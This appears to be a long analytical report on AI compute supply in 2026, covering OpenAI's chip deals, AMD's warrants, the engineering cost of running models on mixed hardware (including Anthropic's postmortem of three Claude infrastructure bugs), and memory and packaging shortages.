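Most of the computing capacity OpenAI added in 2026 was for running models. In January it agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028 from Cerebras, whose very large chips produce answers unusually fast. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that ran on those chips. That month Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips.

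OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June, engineering samples were running in the lab, and the first deployment was due by the end of the year. OpenAI said it went from first design to finished layout in nine months. But in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design work to the middle of 2024, so the chip would reach a data center about two and a half years after work began. They tested the chip in OpenAI's labs, at the company's invitation, and found it better than Nvidia's Blackwell.

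OpenAI still depends on the rest of the supply chain for Jalapeño. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process. OpenAI may not use all of the chips itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of them, which would spread the design cost over more chips than OpenAI needs.

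The latest reported step, OpenAI buying Google's TPUs rather than just renting them, is the least certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported the plan in October. A Bloomberg story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), relied on one unnamed person and gave no terms. Both companies declined to comment.

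| Supplier | Announced | Known to be in use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 gigawatts by 2030, including existing systems | Most of OpenAI's compute | Training and inference |
| AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts, 1 of them binding | First racks, since autumn 2026 | Mainly inference at first |
| Broadcom (OpenAI's own design) | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | Lab samples in June 2026, first deployment due by year's end | Inference |
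| Amazon (Trainium) | About 2 gigawatts | No public figure | Not fully disclosed |
| Cerebras | Up to 750 megawatts through 2028 | At least one small model, since February 2026 | Inference |
| Google (TPU) | Reported plan to buy, no amount | Tests in 2025 | Not disclosed |

The Nvidia figure comes from Jensen Huang, who said in August 2026 that it could grow to about 16 gigawatts, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). If every supplier delivered everything in the table, Nvidia would supply about two fifths of the total and still be the largest single supplier. The plans for AMD and Broadcom are the most likely to shrink.

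OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown of its training by chip, but well over nine tenths of its frontier training probably still runs on Nvidia GPUs. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI built almost all of its core models on them. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had built GPT-5.3-Codex on them too, and its agreement with Nvidia that month set aside 2 gigawatts of the next generation of Nvidia chips for training. Jalapeño and the Cerebras chips can't replace Nvidia's GPUs for training. AMD GPUs and Trainium chips could take over some of it. AMD says that its customers use its GPUs for both training and inference, but it doesn't say which customers do which.

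### What AMD's warrants are worth

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. AMD gave OpenAI one to win its order, and AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes most of the text. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, which would cost it $1.6 million in all. It earns the right in stages:

1. The first block of shares vests, meaning that OpenAI becomes entitled to it, once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt of MI450 GPUs. The last vests when OpenAI has bought all 6 gigawatts. Chips that other companies buy for OpenAI can count.
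2. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600.
3. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use the shares that have vested.

Whatever OpenAI hasn't earned by October 5, 2030 lapses. AMD blacked out the size of each block and the exact conditions.

AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as a "sales discount or allowance", which fairly describes its economics. The size of the discount depends on what OpenAI will pay for the GPUs. AMD said in November 2025 that the deal could bring in well over $100 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Because "well over" is vague, the table uses both $100 billion and $150 billion.

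| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Discount on $100 billion | Discount on $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165, just before the deal | $26 billion | 26% | 18% |
| $484, on November 3, 2026 | $77 billion | 77% | 52% |
| $600, the final target | $96 billion | 96% | 64% |

On the day of the deal, this discount was large but not extraordinary. It grew because AMD's share price roughly tripled. At the November price, OpenAI would get back more than half of what it pays for the chips if it buys all 6 gigawatts and meets every condition.

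AMD pays for this discount in shares, not cash, which leaves its other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. They still gained at first, because AMD's market value rose by more than $60 billion on the day of the announcement, about twice what the warrant's shares were then worth. But the discount depends on AMD's share price, which OpenAI itself can move. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported that the shares had passed the final target in the autumn, and a month later they were at $484. In early December they fell almost 8% in a day after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue target for the quarter, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026).

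The warrant also doesn't help OpenAI with the hardest part, paying for the first gigawatt, because OpenAI gets nothing from it until AMD has delivered that gigawatt. None of the shares had vested by September 26, 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

AMD could have cut its prices instead, but then every customer would have paid less. A warrant that begins at one gigawatt lowers the price only for buyers of that size, so a developer that wants 5,000 GPUs pays the ordinary price. So far the two buyers have been OpenAI and Meta. Boardroom Alpha reports that AMD gave Meta a nearly identical warrant in February 2026. Meta had far more money of its own than OpenAI did.

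### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia has mostly defended its position by investing in its customer rather than lowering prices. Its letter of intent proposed investing $100 billion in OpenAI, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang had said a few weeks earlier that Nvidia earns about $35 billion from a gigawatt, so the investment would have covered a little under 30% of OpenAI's purchases. This is close to the saving Patel and colleagues estimated.

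AMD's warrant acts as a discount because it lets OpenAI buy AMD shares for almost nothing. Nvidia instead pays cash for OpenAI shares. If it pays a fair price, OpenAI has raised money from a supplier rather than received a discount. The benefit is that OpenAI could get very large amounts of money quickly from an investor with its own reasons to want OpenAI to grow.

Nvidia's investment also turned out much smaller than $100 billion. In February 2026 it put in $30 billion for about 3.5% of OpenAI, and Huang said soon afterwards that the full $100 billion was probably not going to happen. Over 12 gigawatts, $30 billion is $2.5 billion per gigawatt, or about 7% of Nvidia's sales per gigawatt, so the estimate of a 30% saving now looks too high.

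The other tool is credit support, in which a chip seller promises to repay some of a buyer's debt if the buyer can't, so lenders charge less interest. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Nvidia was discussing guarantees for some of the loans OpenAI would need for its own data centers. The debt behind Anthropic's TPU lease, which has interest rates of 5.75% and 8.5%, gives an idea of what a guarantee is worth. On a loan repaid in equal installments over five years, payments at the lower rate are about 7% smaller, though Broadcom's backing doesn't explain the whole gap between the rates. A guarantee can matter more than that saving, since a young company might not get the loan at all without one.

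Chip sellers now compete by investing even in customers that don't need the money. AMD said in October that it would put $1 billion into Meta's share offering, after Nvidia had put in $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*).

These deals lower the cost of compute for the developers that were already spending the most. OpenAI's rivals of similar size can get similar terms, as Meta and Anthropic did, so the deals probably don't decide which of them wins. But a newcomer that pays full price for the same chips falls further behind.

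### Can smaller customers use what OpenAI paid for?

The best reply is that some customer has to buy first. AMD needed large orders to justify a rack-sized system and years of software work, and anyone can use the results. Nvidia's position also depends on software that early customers helped improve.

Some evidence for this comes from software. OpenAI and AMD work together on Triton, an open-source language for writing GPU programs, and AMD's ROCm is also largely open source. The latest version, ROCm 10, starts large clusters faster and recovers better from faults in long runs, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of AMD's November earnings call. AMD also said on the call that one engineer at Anthropic, using Claude, got Anthropic's latest model running well on a rack of older AMD GPUs in a weekend. A small team could now try the same thing.

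It is harder to credit the warrants with these improvements. AMD said ROCm 7 made training up to three times as fast as ROCm 6, but it released ROCm 7 before it signed the OpenAI deal. OpenAI dates its technical work with AMD to the MI300X, a chip from 2023. Zyphra, the clearest case of an outsider training on AMD hardware, also trained its models on that chip, so its work owes little to the 2025 agreement. AMD's software would have improved anyway, though the large orders may have sped this up.

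The hardware is spreading more slowly. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had the first of AMD's new Helios racks running, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were to begin shipping the racks in the last quarter of 2026, which would let ordinary companies order one from their usual supplier. AMD (2026) also lists smaller clouds as Helios customers, including Cirrascale, Vultr and TensorWave. AMD had earlier announced a cluster of 50,000 MI450 GPUs at Oracle that outside customers could rent.

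How soon a small developer can get AMD chips depends on how many orders are ahead of it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that demand exceeded supply. AMD's customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts of its chips in 2027, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together have agreements for up to 14 gigawatts. At the 2027 rate, filling those agreements in full would take nearly five years of AMD's output, though much of the 14 gigawatts isn't binding and AMD expects to grow.

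## The engineering work of using more than one kind of chip

A developer that gets AMD's GPUs still has to make its programs run well on them. Getting a model to run at all on an unfamiliar chip has become fairly easy. Making it fast and making sure it gives the same results take much longer, and the developer has to repeat this work for each additional kind of chip. The work costs about as much for five thousand chips as for a million, so it burdens small developers much more.

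### Moving a training program to another chip

Kernels, the lowest level of the software, are short routines that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A fast kernel has to fit the chip's memory and arithmetic units closely, so engineers usually have to rewrite it for another chip. The compiler, one level above the kernels, is a program that turns the developer's code into instructions for the chip. Engineers have to learn which code the new chip's compiler handles badly and change that code.

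Number formats cause subtler problems. Most training uses 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. One common format, bf16, keeps two or three significant digits, so it stores 0.4008 and 0.4012 as the same number, while the 32-bit format fp32 keeps them distinct. Chips differ in where they switch between formats. They also add long lists of numbers in different orders, which can change the total when the hardware rounds after every step. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

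These differences can build up over a model's many layers until its answers change, as Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. They cite an Epoch AI test in which the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on a set of hard science questions, depending on which company ran it. A gap that large probably comes more from faulty settings than from the chips.

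Developers also have to convert checkpoints, which save the model's parameters and the rest of a training run's state. Each checkpoint is stored in pieces that match how the developer split the model across its chips. A different machine needs a different split, so software has to reassemble the pieces and divide them again. The new chips round differently, so the run won't continue exactly as before, and engineers have to check that the difference is harmless.

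Large runs also have to keep going when hardware fails. If each chip, with its share of the server and cables, fails once in five years, a run on 100,000 chips loses one about every 26 minutes. The software that detects the failure, removes the chip and restarts from a checkpoint relies on error reports that differ between suppliers.

Small developers can struggle to keep a cluster running even with Nvidia's chips. Yi Tay, a co-founder of the startup Reka, wrote in 2024 that the GPU clusters it rented ranged from passable to unusable, and that the worst failed every few hours. A team that spends most of its time keeping one cluster running has little left to port its software to another kind of chip.

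### One operation on three chips

Attention, the central operation in most language models, shows how much the work differs. For each token, the model scores how relevant every other token is and uses the scores to mix information from them. It computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, d is the width of Q and K, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a text of 100,000 tokens, QKᵀ has 10 billion entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 20 gigabytes, and a model does many such calculations side by side. Fast kernels therefore compute QKᵀ in small blocks and discard each one after use.

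On an Nvidia GPU, a developer normally calls a ready-made kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The kernel accepts tables of any length, so a longer text needs no special preparation.

Google's TPU does its multiplications in large units that work best on wide tables. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models fix the attention width at 64, while current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256. Engineers have to decide before pretraining whether to keep the width and lose some speed or change it, because a different width means a different model. The TPU's compiler, XLA, also prepares instructions for tables of a particular size, so a text of a new length can force it to compile again. To avoid this, engineers pad texts to a few standard lengths, but padding 1,100 tokens to 2,048 leaves nearly half the table empty.

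Amazon's new PyTorch software for Trainium also requires fixed sizes for compiled models and recompiles for each new size, according to the Korean-language post *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026). A developer that wants its own block-by-block attention kernel on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips has to write it separately in CUDA, Pallas and the Neuron Kernel Interface.

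The networks between chips differ too. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so at each such layer every chip may have to send tokens to every other chip. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, switches connect every pair of GPUs. Google links TPUs in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, so a message between distant chips has to pass through the chips in between. The average trip is about three links in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus of 64 chips and six in an 8 × 8 × 8 torus of 512. The same exchange therefore takes up more of the network as the torus grows, unless engineers change which chips hold which experts.

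### What PyTorch now hides

Most researchers write models in PyTorch, an open-source library that Meta started, and some use Google's JAX. Each kind of chip needs its own software beneath these libraries.

| Layer | Nvidia | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to PyTorch | Built in | TorchTPU | TorchNeuron | Built in |
| Compiler and basic software | CUDA | XLA | Neuron | ROCm |
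| Hand-written kernels | CUDA | Pallas | Neuron Kernel Interface | HIP, which resembles CUDA |

Google's and Amazon's chips worked poorly with PyTorch until very recently. Google's first software for running PyTorch on its chips, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. According to the TorchTPU team's *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026), developers using it had to change their code, wait through long compilations and do without eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Researchers rely on eager mode to find mistakes. One outside user of PyTorch/XLA complained of training runs that hung silently after eight hours.

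Google began developing TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released it as open source on October 20, 2026. The same day, Amazon released a public beta of TorchNeuron for its Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. With either, a developer can move a model to that company's chips by changing "cuda" in the code to "tpu" or "neuron", according to the TorchTPU team and *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026). Google's team has checked that TorchTPU runs the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

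The TorchTPU team says the one-word change does not give full speed, since a model's table sizes and its division across chips may suit a GPU better. Kernels also remain specific to the TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, although programs that serve models to users can now share most of their other code across chips. So the new software is most useful for trying a model or adapting an existing one, while a developer with a billion-dollar compute bill still needs specialists. According to Lockwood, Anthropic appears to use JAX, which would make TPUs easier to adopt because JAX was built to work with XLA.

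Google and Meta engineers told a conference in 2026 that "mixed fleets are the new standard" (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, in *TorchTPU*). That may be true of the largest companies, but most open-weight models show no sign of mixed fleets. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation and code of 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for signs of which chips they were trained on. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models and no sign of any chip for at least 40%, so Nvidia accounts for at least two thirds of the models with any sign. The method probably overstates Nvidia's share, because it treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, and PyTorch code often mentions CUDA by default. It also leaves out closed models such as Claude.

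### Three faults in Claude

Errors can slip in when a company runs the same model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic's customers found in the summer of 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's own account (McAllister, 2025), describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September and made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a coming version that could read much longer texts. A routine change to how it spread requests across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and fewer than 0.0004%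 on Google's.

On August 25 Anthropic introduced the second fault, a wrong setting on its TPU servers. It sometimes caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or to make obvious mistakes in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third fault came from the TPU's compiler. When Claude writes, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks at random among the most likely ones. To find them quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to miss only unlikely tokens. But the model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format (bf16) and the compiler moved some of the work to a 32-bit one (fp32), so two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem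 in December 2024. In late August its engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that made the approximate method return completely wrong results for some batch sizes. Unrelated changes, such as turning on debugging tools, could make the bug appear or disappear.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its scores barely moved. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic has since added more sensitive tests, which it runs on the live system. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly slower.

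Only the second and third faults were related to the kind of chip, and Anthropic published no share of requests for either. The 16% came from a mistake that a company with only Nvidia GPUs could also make. But having three platforms made the faults harder to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the effect on development speed and customer experience. When users complained again in the spring of 2026, Anthropic traced the problem to changes in its products and said that the systems running the models were unaffected (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

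All three faults affected models that Anthropic had already trained. A similar error during training could be worse, because it might slightly degrade what the model learns without producing an obvious symptom such as a stray Thai character.

Anthropic's software for assigning jobs to chips, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", took "years of significant investment to build", according to the filing that Forlini quotes. Anthropic also had a lot of help from its suppliers. Its engineers talk with Amazon's almost every day, on subjects from low-level tuning to the design of the next Trainium, according to Futurum's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*. A developer that rents a few hundred chips is unlikely to get as much help.

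### How large a fleet justifies a second chip

Let a developer spend F a year on compute, and let a second kind of chip cut that bill by a fraction x. A porting team of N people costs N·w, where w is the yearly cost of one engineer. The second chip pays for itself when xF is greater than N·w, or

F > N·w/x

Suppose an engineer costs $1 million a year, including pay and chips for testing. Suppose also that a developer moves half its work to a chip that is 30% cheaper, about the discount Patel and colleagues estimated for Anthropic's TPUs. The developer's total chip bill then falls by 15%. The team sizes in the table are guesses. Five people might adapt open software, fifty might rebuild a training system, and five hundred might support several chips at the frontier.

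| Compute bill per year | Saving at 15% | Net gain with 5 engineers | With 50 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | −$42.5 million | −$492.5 million |
| $1 billion | $150 million | $145 million | $100 million | −$350 million |
| $50 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.45 billion | $7 billion |

The break-even bill is about $33 million for the smallest team, $333 million for the middle one and $3.3 billion for the largest. A 15% saving on Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 would have been worth about $1.3 billion, enough to pay more than 2,600 engineers for those six months.

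The thresholds are probably too low. If porting takes a year and the chip stays in use for three, the developer pays its team for three years and saves money for two, which raises each threshold by half. Small customers also get smaller discounts. Suppliers claim larger savings. AWS, for example, quotes the software company Red Hat as getting "up to 50% better price-performance" when running models on Amazon's Inferentia chips, which at best means the same work for a third less money.

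When Nvidia's chips are sold out, porting software to another chip can be worthwhile for a smaller fleet even if it saves no money, because the alternative may be no chips at all. A small developer can also avoid maintaining two sets of software by using only one kind of non-Nvidia chip, as Zyphra mostly did with AMD. The developer's engineers then lose the ready-made CUDA code that others share.

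### Coding agents and borrowed expertise

The best objection to this arithmetic is that N is falling quickly. Much of porting is translating working code and running it until the numbers match, which suits AI coding agents well. One Anthropic engineer moved a model to AMD GPUs in a weekend with Claude's help. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024.

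Neither figure measures porting directly. The weekend port came from a company that already had years of experience with several chips, and AMD had a reason to publicize it. Running a finished model is also easier than training one. PitchBook's figures cover all kinds of code, and eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many finished ports. The public evidence on low-level chip code is still mostly anecdotes from companies that sell chips or models, so it is hard to say how far N has fallen.

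Small developers can also use engineering work that others have done. Hugging Face's libraries now treat Trainium as an ordinary device, and vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, can run PyTorch models on TPUs without changes to their code. Tuning a particular model still takes time. Amazon and the speech company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

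Checking that the ported code works correctly is likely to be the last part of the work to get cheap. An AI agent can write a kernel and compare its output with the original's on thousands of examples, but the compiler bug at Anthropic appeared only with certain batch sizes and disappeared when debugging tools were on. Finding errors like that takes a lot of testing on large numbers of chips, which the largest developers can best afford.

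Even so, cheaper porting should help smaller developers more than the leaders. If agents let five people do the work of fifty, a company with a $50 billion compute bill saves $45 million, less than 1% of what its second chip already saves it. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on compute, the same change turns a $35 million loss from adding a second chip into a $10 million gain.

AI could also make chips cheaper to design. Anthropic has been testing how much Claude can help it design its own chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. In the earlier example, a $1 billion design broke even at about 56,000 chips. If AI halved the design cost, it would break even at about 28,000. That is still far more chips than most startups use, but it would make custom chips practical for developers much smaller than Google or Amazon.

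## Memory and packaging: the supplies every chip designer shares

A new chip design adds to the world's computing power only if factories can make it in addition to the chips they already make. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* gives the skeptical view that companies with their own chip designs still compete for the same few suppliers. TSMC makes most of the processors and packages most of the finished chips. Apart from what China makes for its own chip designers, nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese designers are even shorter of HBM than their foreign competitors. If these suppliers have no spare capacity, an extra chip from Google or AMD means one fewer from Nvidia.

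### How HBM uses up memory factories

Ordinary memory (DRAM) sits in modules several centimeters from the processor and sends data over a fairly narrow set of wires. An accelerator needs data much faster, so makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack the memory chips and run thousands of copper connections vertically through them. They grind the silicon until it is thinner than a human hair, then bond eight or twelve layers on top of a base chip that handles traffic to the processor. One stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, moves about a terabyte a second, more than twenty times as much as an ordinary server module. The B200, a Blackwell chip, gets its 192 gigabytes from eight stacks.

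Stacking memory chips takes a lot of silicon. The vertical connections need space, so each chip is larger for the same amount of memory. Faults also add up, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks work. At 97%, about 69% do. Micron said in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary server memory. That ratio may rise because Samsung's next two generations will have larger chips and additional wiring steps. Samsung expects these changes to limit output, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, a Korean report on its October earnings call.

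A memory maker can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. Ordinary memory is also very profitable now. SK hynix and Micron both say that higher HBM prices are narrowing the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary memory, which suggests that HBM had been earning less. Accelerator makers therefore have to outbid buyers of server and phone memory for the same wafers.

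### How CoWoS joins memory to the processor

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring much finer than a circuit board's. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, which carries power and signals between the chips and the rest of the server.

Packages are also growing. Engineers measure their size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 860 square millimeters. TSMC now mass-produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. By area alone, a standard wafer has room for about sixteen packages at five reticles each, nine at nine reticles, or five at fourteen reticles. If TSMC doubled its CoWoS wafer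 output while moving every customer from five reticles to nine, it would make only about a tenth more packages, though each would hold more processors and memory.

Packaging capacity is the quickest to expand. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). A memory factory takes more than three years from the start of construction to production, and Samsung doesn't expect much new supply before 2028 (董, *三星电话会*). To relieve the shortage in 2026, the memory makers would have had to start building by 2023, when the industry was in a deep slump.

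### Sold out, and for how long

The memory makers' latest results show how scarce their products are.

| Company | Profit margin, latest quarter | Output already sold | Long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 80% (operating) | All DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting deals still in negotiation | 14 customers, with more than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
| Samsung | 72% (operating, chip division) | All HBM for 2027 | 10 customers, and 10 more in talks |
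| Micron | 87% (gross) | More than 75% of 2027 output | 26 agreements, some running to 2031 |

SK hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Its average DRAM price rose by nearly 30% that quarter, about as fast as in the previous one. Micron earned its 87% margin mostly through higher prices (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). Rental prices for accelerators also rose in 2026, even for chips several years old.

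Customers pay far in advance to secure supply. Micron's agreements cover about $150 billion of future sales and oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the memory. According to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), customers have backed these agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. That averages more than $1.2 billion per agreement. SK hynix also takes deposits, usually on five-year contracts.

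SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so true demand is probably lower.

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). It also forecasts that nine of them will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Together, these forecasts imply that memory spending would rise from about $450 billion to $1 trillion, while spending on everything else stayed at about $500 billion. The 68% is probably too high, because other spending is unlikely to stay flat when Nvidia's sales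 are growing so fast. Still, much of the money that cloud companies are adding to their budgets will buy the same memory at a higher price.

TSMC's gross margin slipped to 66.4% in the third quarter, so it has not raised prices the way the memory makers have. Instead, it decides which customers get its scarce capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still had most of TSMC's advanced fabrication and packaging capacity in September, while Amazon's chip unit had gained some capacity on the 3-nanometer process.

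Nvidia is also locking in its suppliers. Its supply and capacity commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. The article argues that this keeps rivals from getting enough capacity. The increase exceeds the total value of Micron's long-term agreements.

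### The $2 trillion in commitments

In August 2026, Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, counted nearly $2 trillion of commitments by the largest technology companies, ranging from $811 billion at Google to $57 billion at Apple. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported the $811 billion in a quarterly filing as its purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June (Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*).

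Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, went through the filings for the end of September and found that each company counts differently.

| Company | Commitments, September 30, 2026 | How the company counts | Leases not yet started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Includes open orders; uses the contract maximum where price or volume can change | $130.5 billion |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | Only commitments it can't cancel; uses the minimum for variable deals | $355.7 billion |
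| Amazon | $159.6 billion for property and equipment, plus $94.8 billion for energy, content and software | Leaves out ordinary orders it can cancel; uses the minimum | $164.9 billion |
| Microsoft | No total | | |

Shilov's article puts Microsoft near the top, so its Microsoft figure probably came from the annual report for the year to June. The totals can't be meaningfully added up, and "hardware and memory" is too narrow a description because they include electricity contracts that run to 2054, video licenses and, in Meta's case, cloud services from other companies. None of the figures shows HBM separately.

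The filings are still good evidence of who has reserved future supply. Alphabet's commitments grew by about $113 billion in three months, if the June and September figures measure the same thing. Its long-term supply agreements reserve production capacity through 2032. Microsoft warns investors that it may be able to get scarce supplies only by signing long-term commitments. Developers that can't sign them have to wait for the remaining supply.

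### What a new vendor does to total compute

Suppose memory makers produce 2.88 billion gigabytes of HBM in a year, enough for 10 million Nvidia chips with 288 gigabytes each, the amount in the GB300, a newer Blackwell version. If a new vendor outbids Nvidia for a fifth of that memory, Nvidia makes 8 million chips instead of 10 million. Total compute then depends on how much the new vendor gets from each gigabyte.

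| The new vendor's chip | Number made | Total compute, in millions of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to Nvidia's | 2 million | 10.0 |
| Same memory, 10% slower | 2 million | 9.8 |
| Same memory, 25% faster | 2 million | 10.5 |
| Same speed, 192 gigabytes | 3 million | 11.0 |

If the new vendor's share of the memory is *s* and its compute per gigabyte is *r* times Nvidia's, total compute changes by a fraction s(r − 1). A rival whose chip has as much memory as Nvidia's but slightly less compute does not increase the total. Google's seventh-generation TPU roughly fits that description when compared with the B200.

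In the last row, using less memory per chip lets the vendor make 3 million chips instead of 2 million, but making them takes 50% more processors and packages, which are also scarce. Having less memory also makes each chip worse for large models.

Shorter stacks also let chip designers build more accelerators from the same supply of memory, and SK hynix says some customers are moving from twelve layers to eight for this reason. The layers in two chips' twelve-layer stacks are enough for three chips with eight-layer stacks, and each stack still moves data about as fast. Press reports name Nvidia as one of these customers, so a new vendor can't assume that it alone will have this advantage. Cerebras's chips use no HBM because they keep data in memory on the processor itself, but they still need TSMC's wafers.

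Even if total compute doesn't change, a new vendor can change who gets it. AMD would widen the frontier if its sales to newcomers replaced Nvidia's sales to Microsoft. But so far its largest orders have come from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

Competition for memory also limits how much a rival can cut prices. If the price of HBM doubled, Epoch AI's estimate of what a B200 costs to make would rise from $6,400 to $9,300, and a rival with the same costs and a 50% margin would have to charge $18,600 instead of $12,800. If Nvidia kept its price at $35,000, which would still leave it a 73% margin, the saving on an installed rack would shrink from a little over a quarter to about a fifth. Much of what Nvidia lost to competition would go to the memory makers.

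### A new buyer against an owner of old chips

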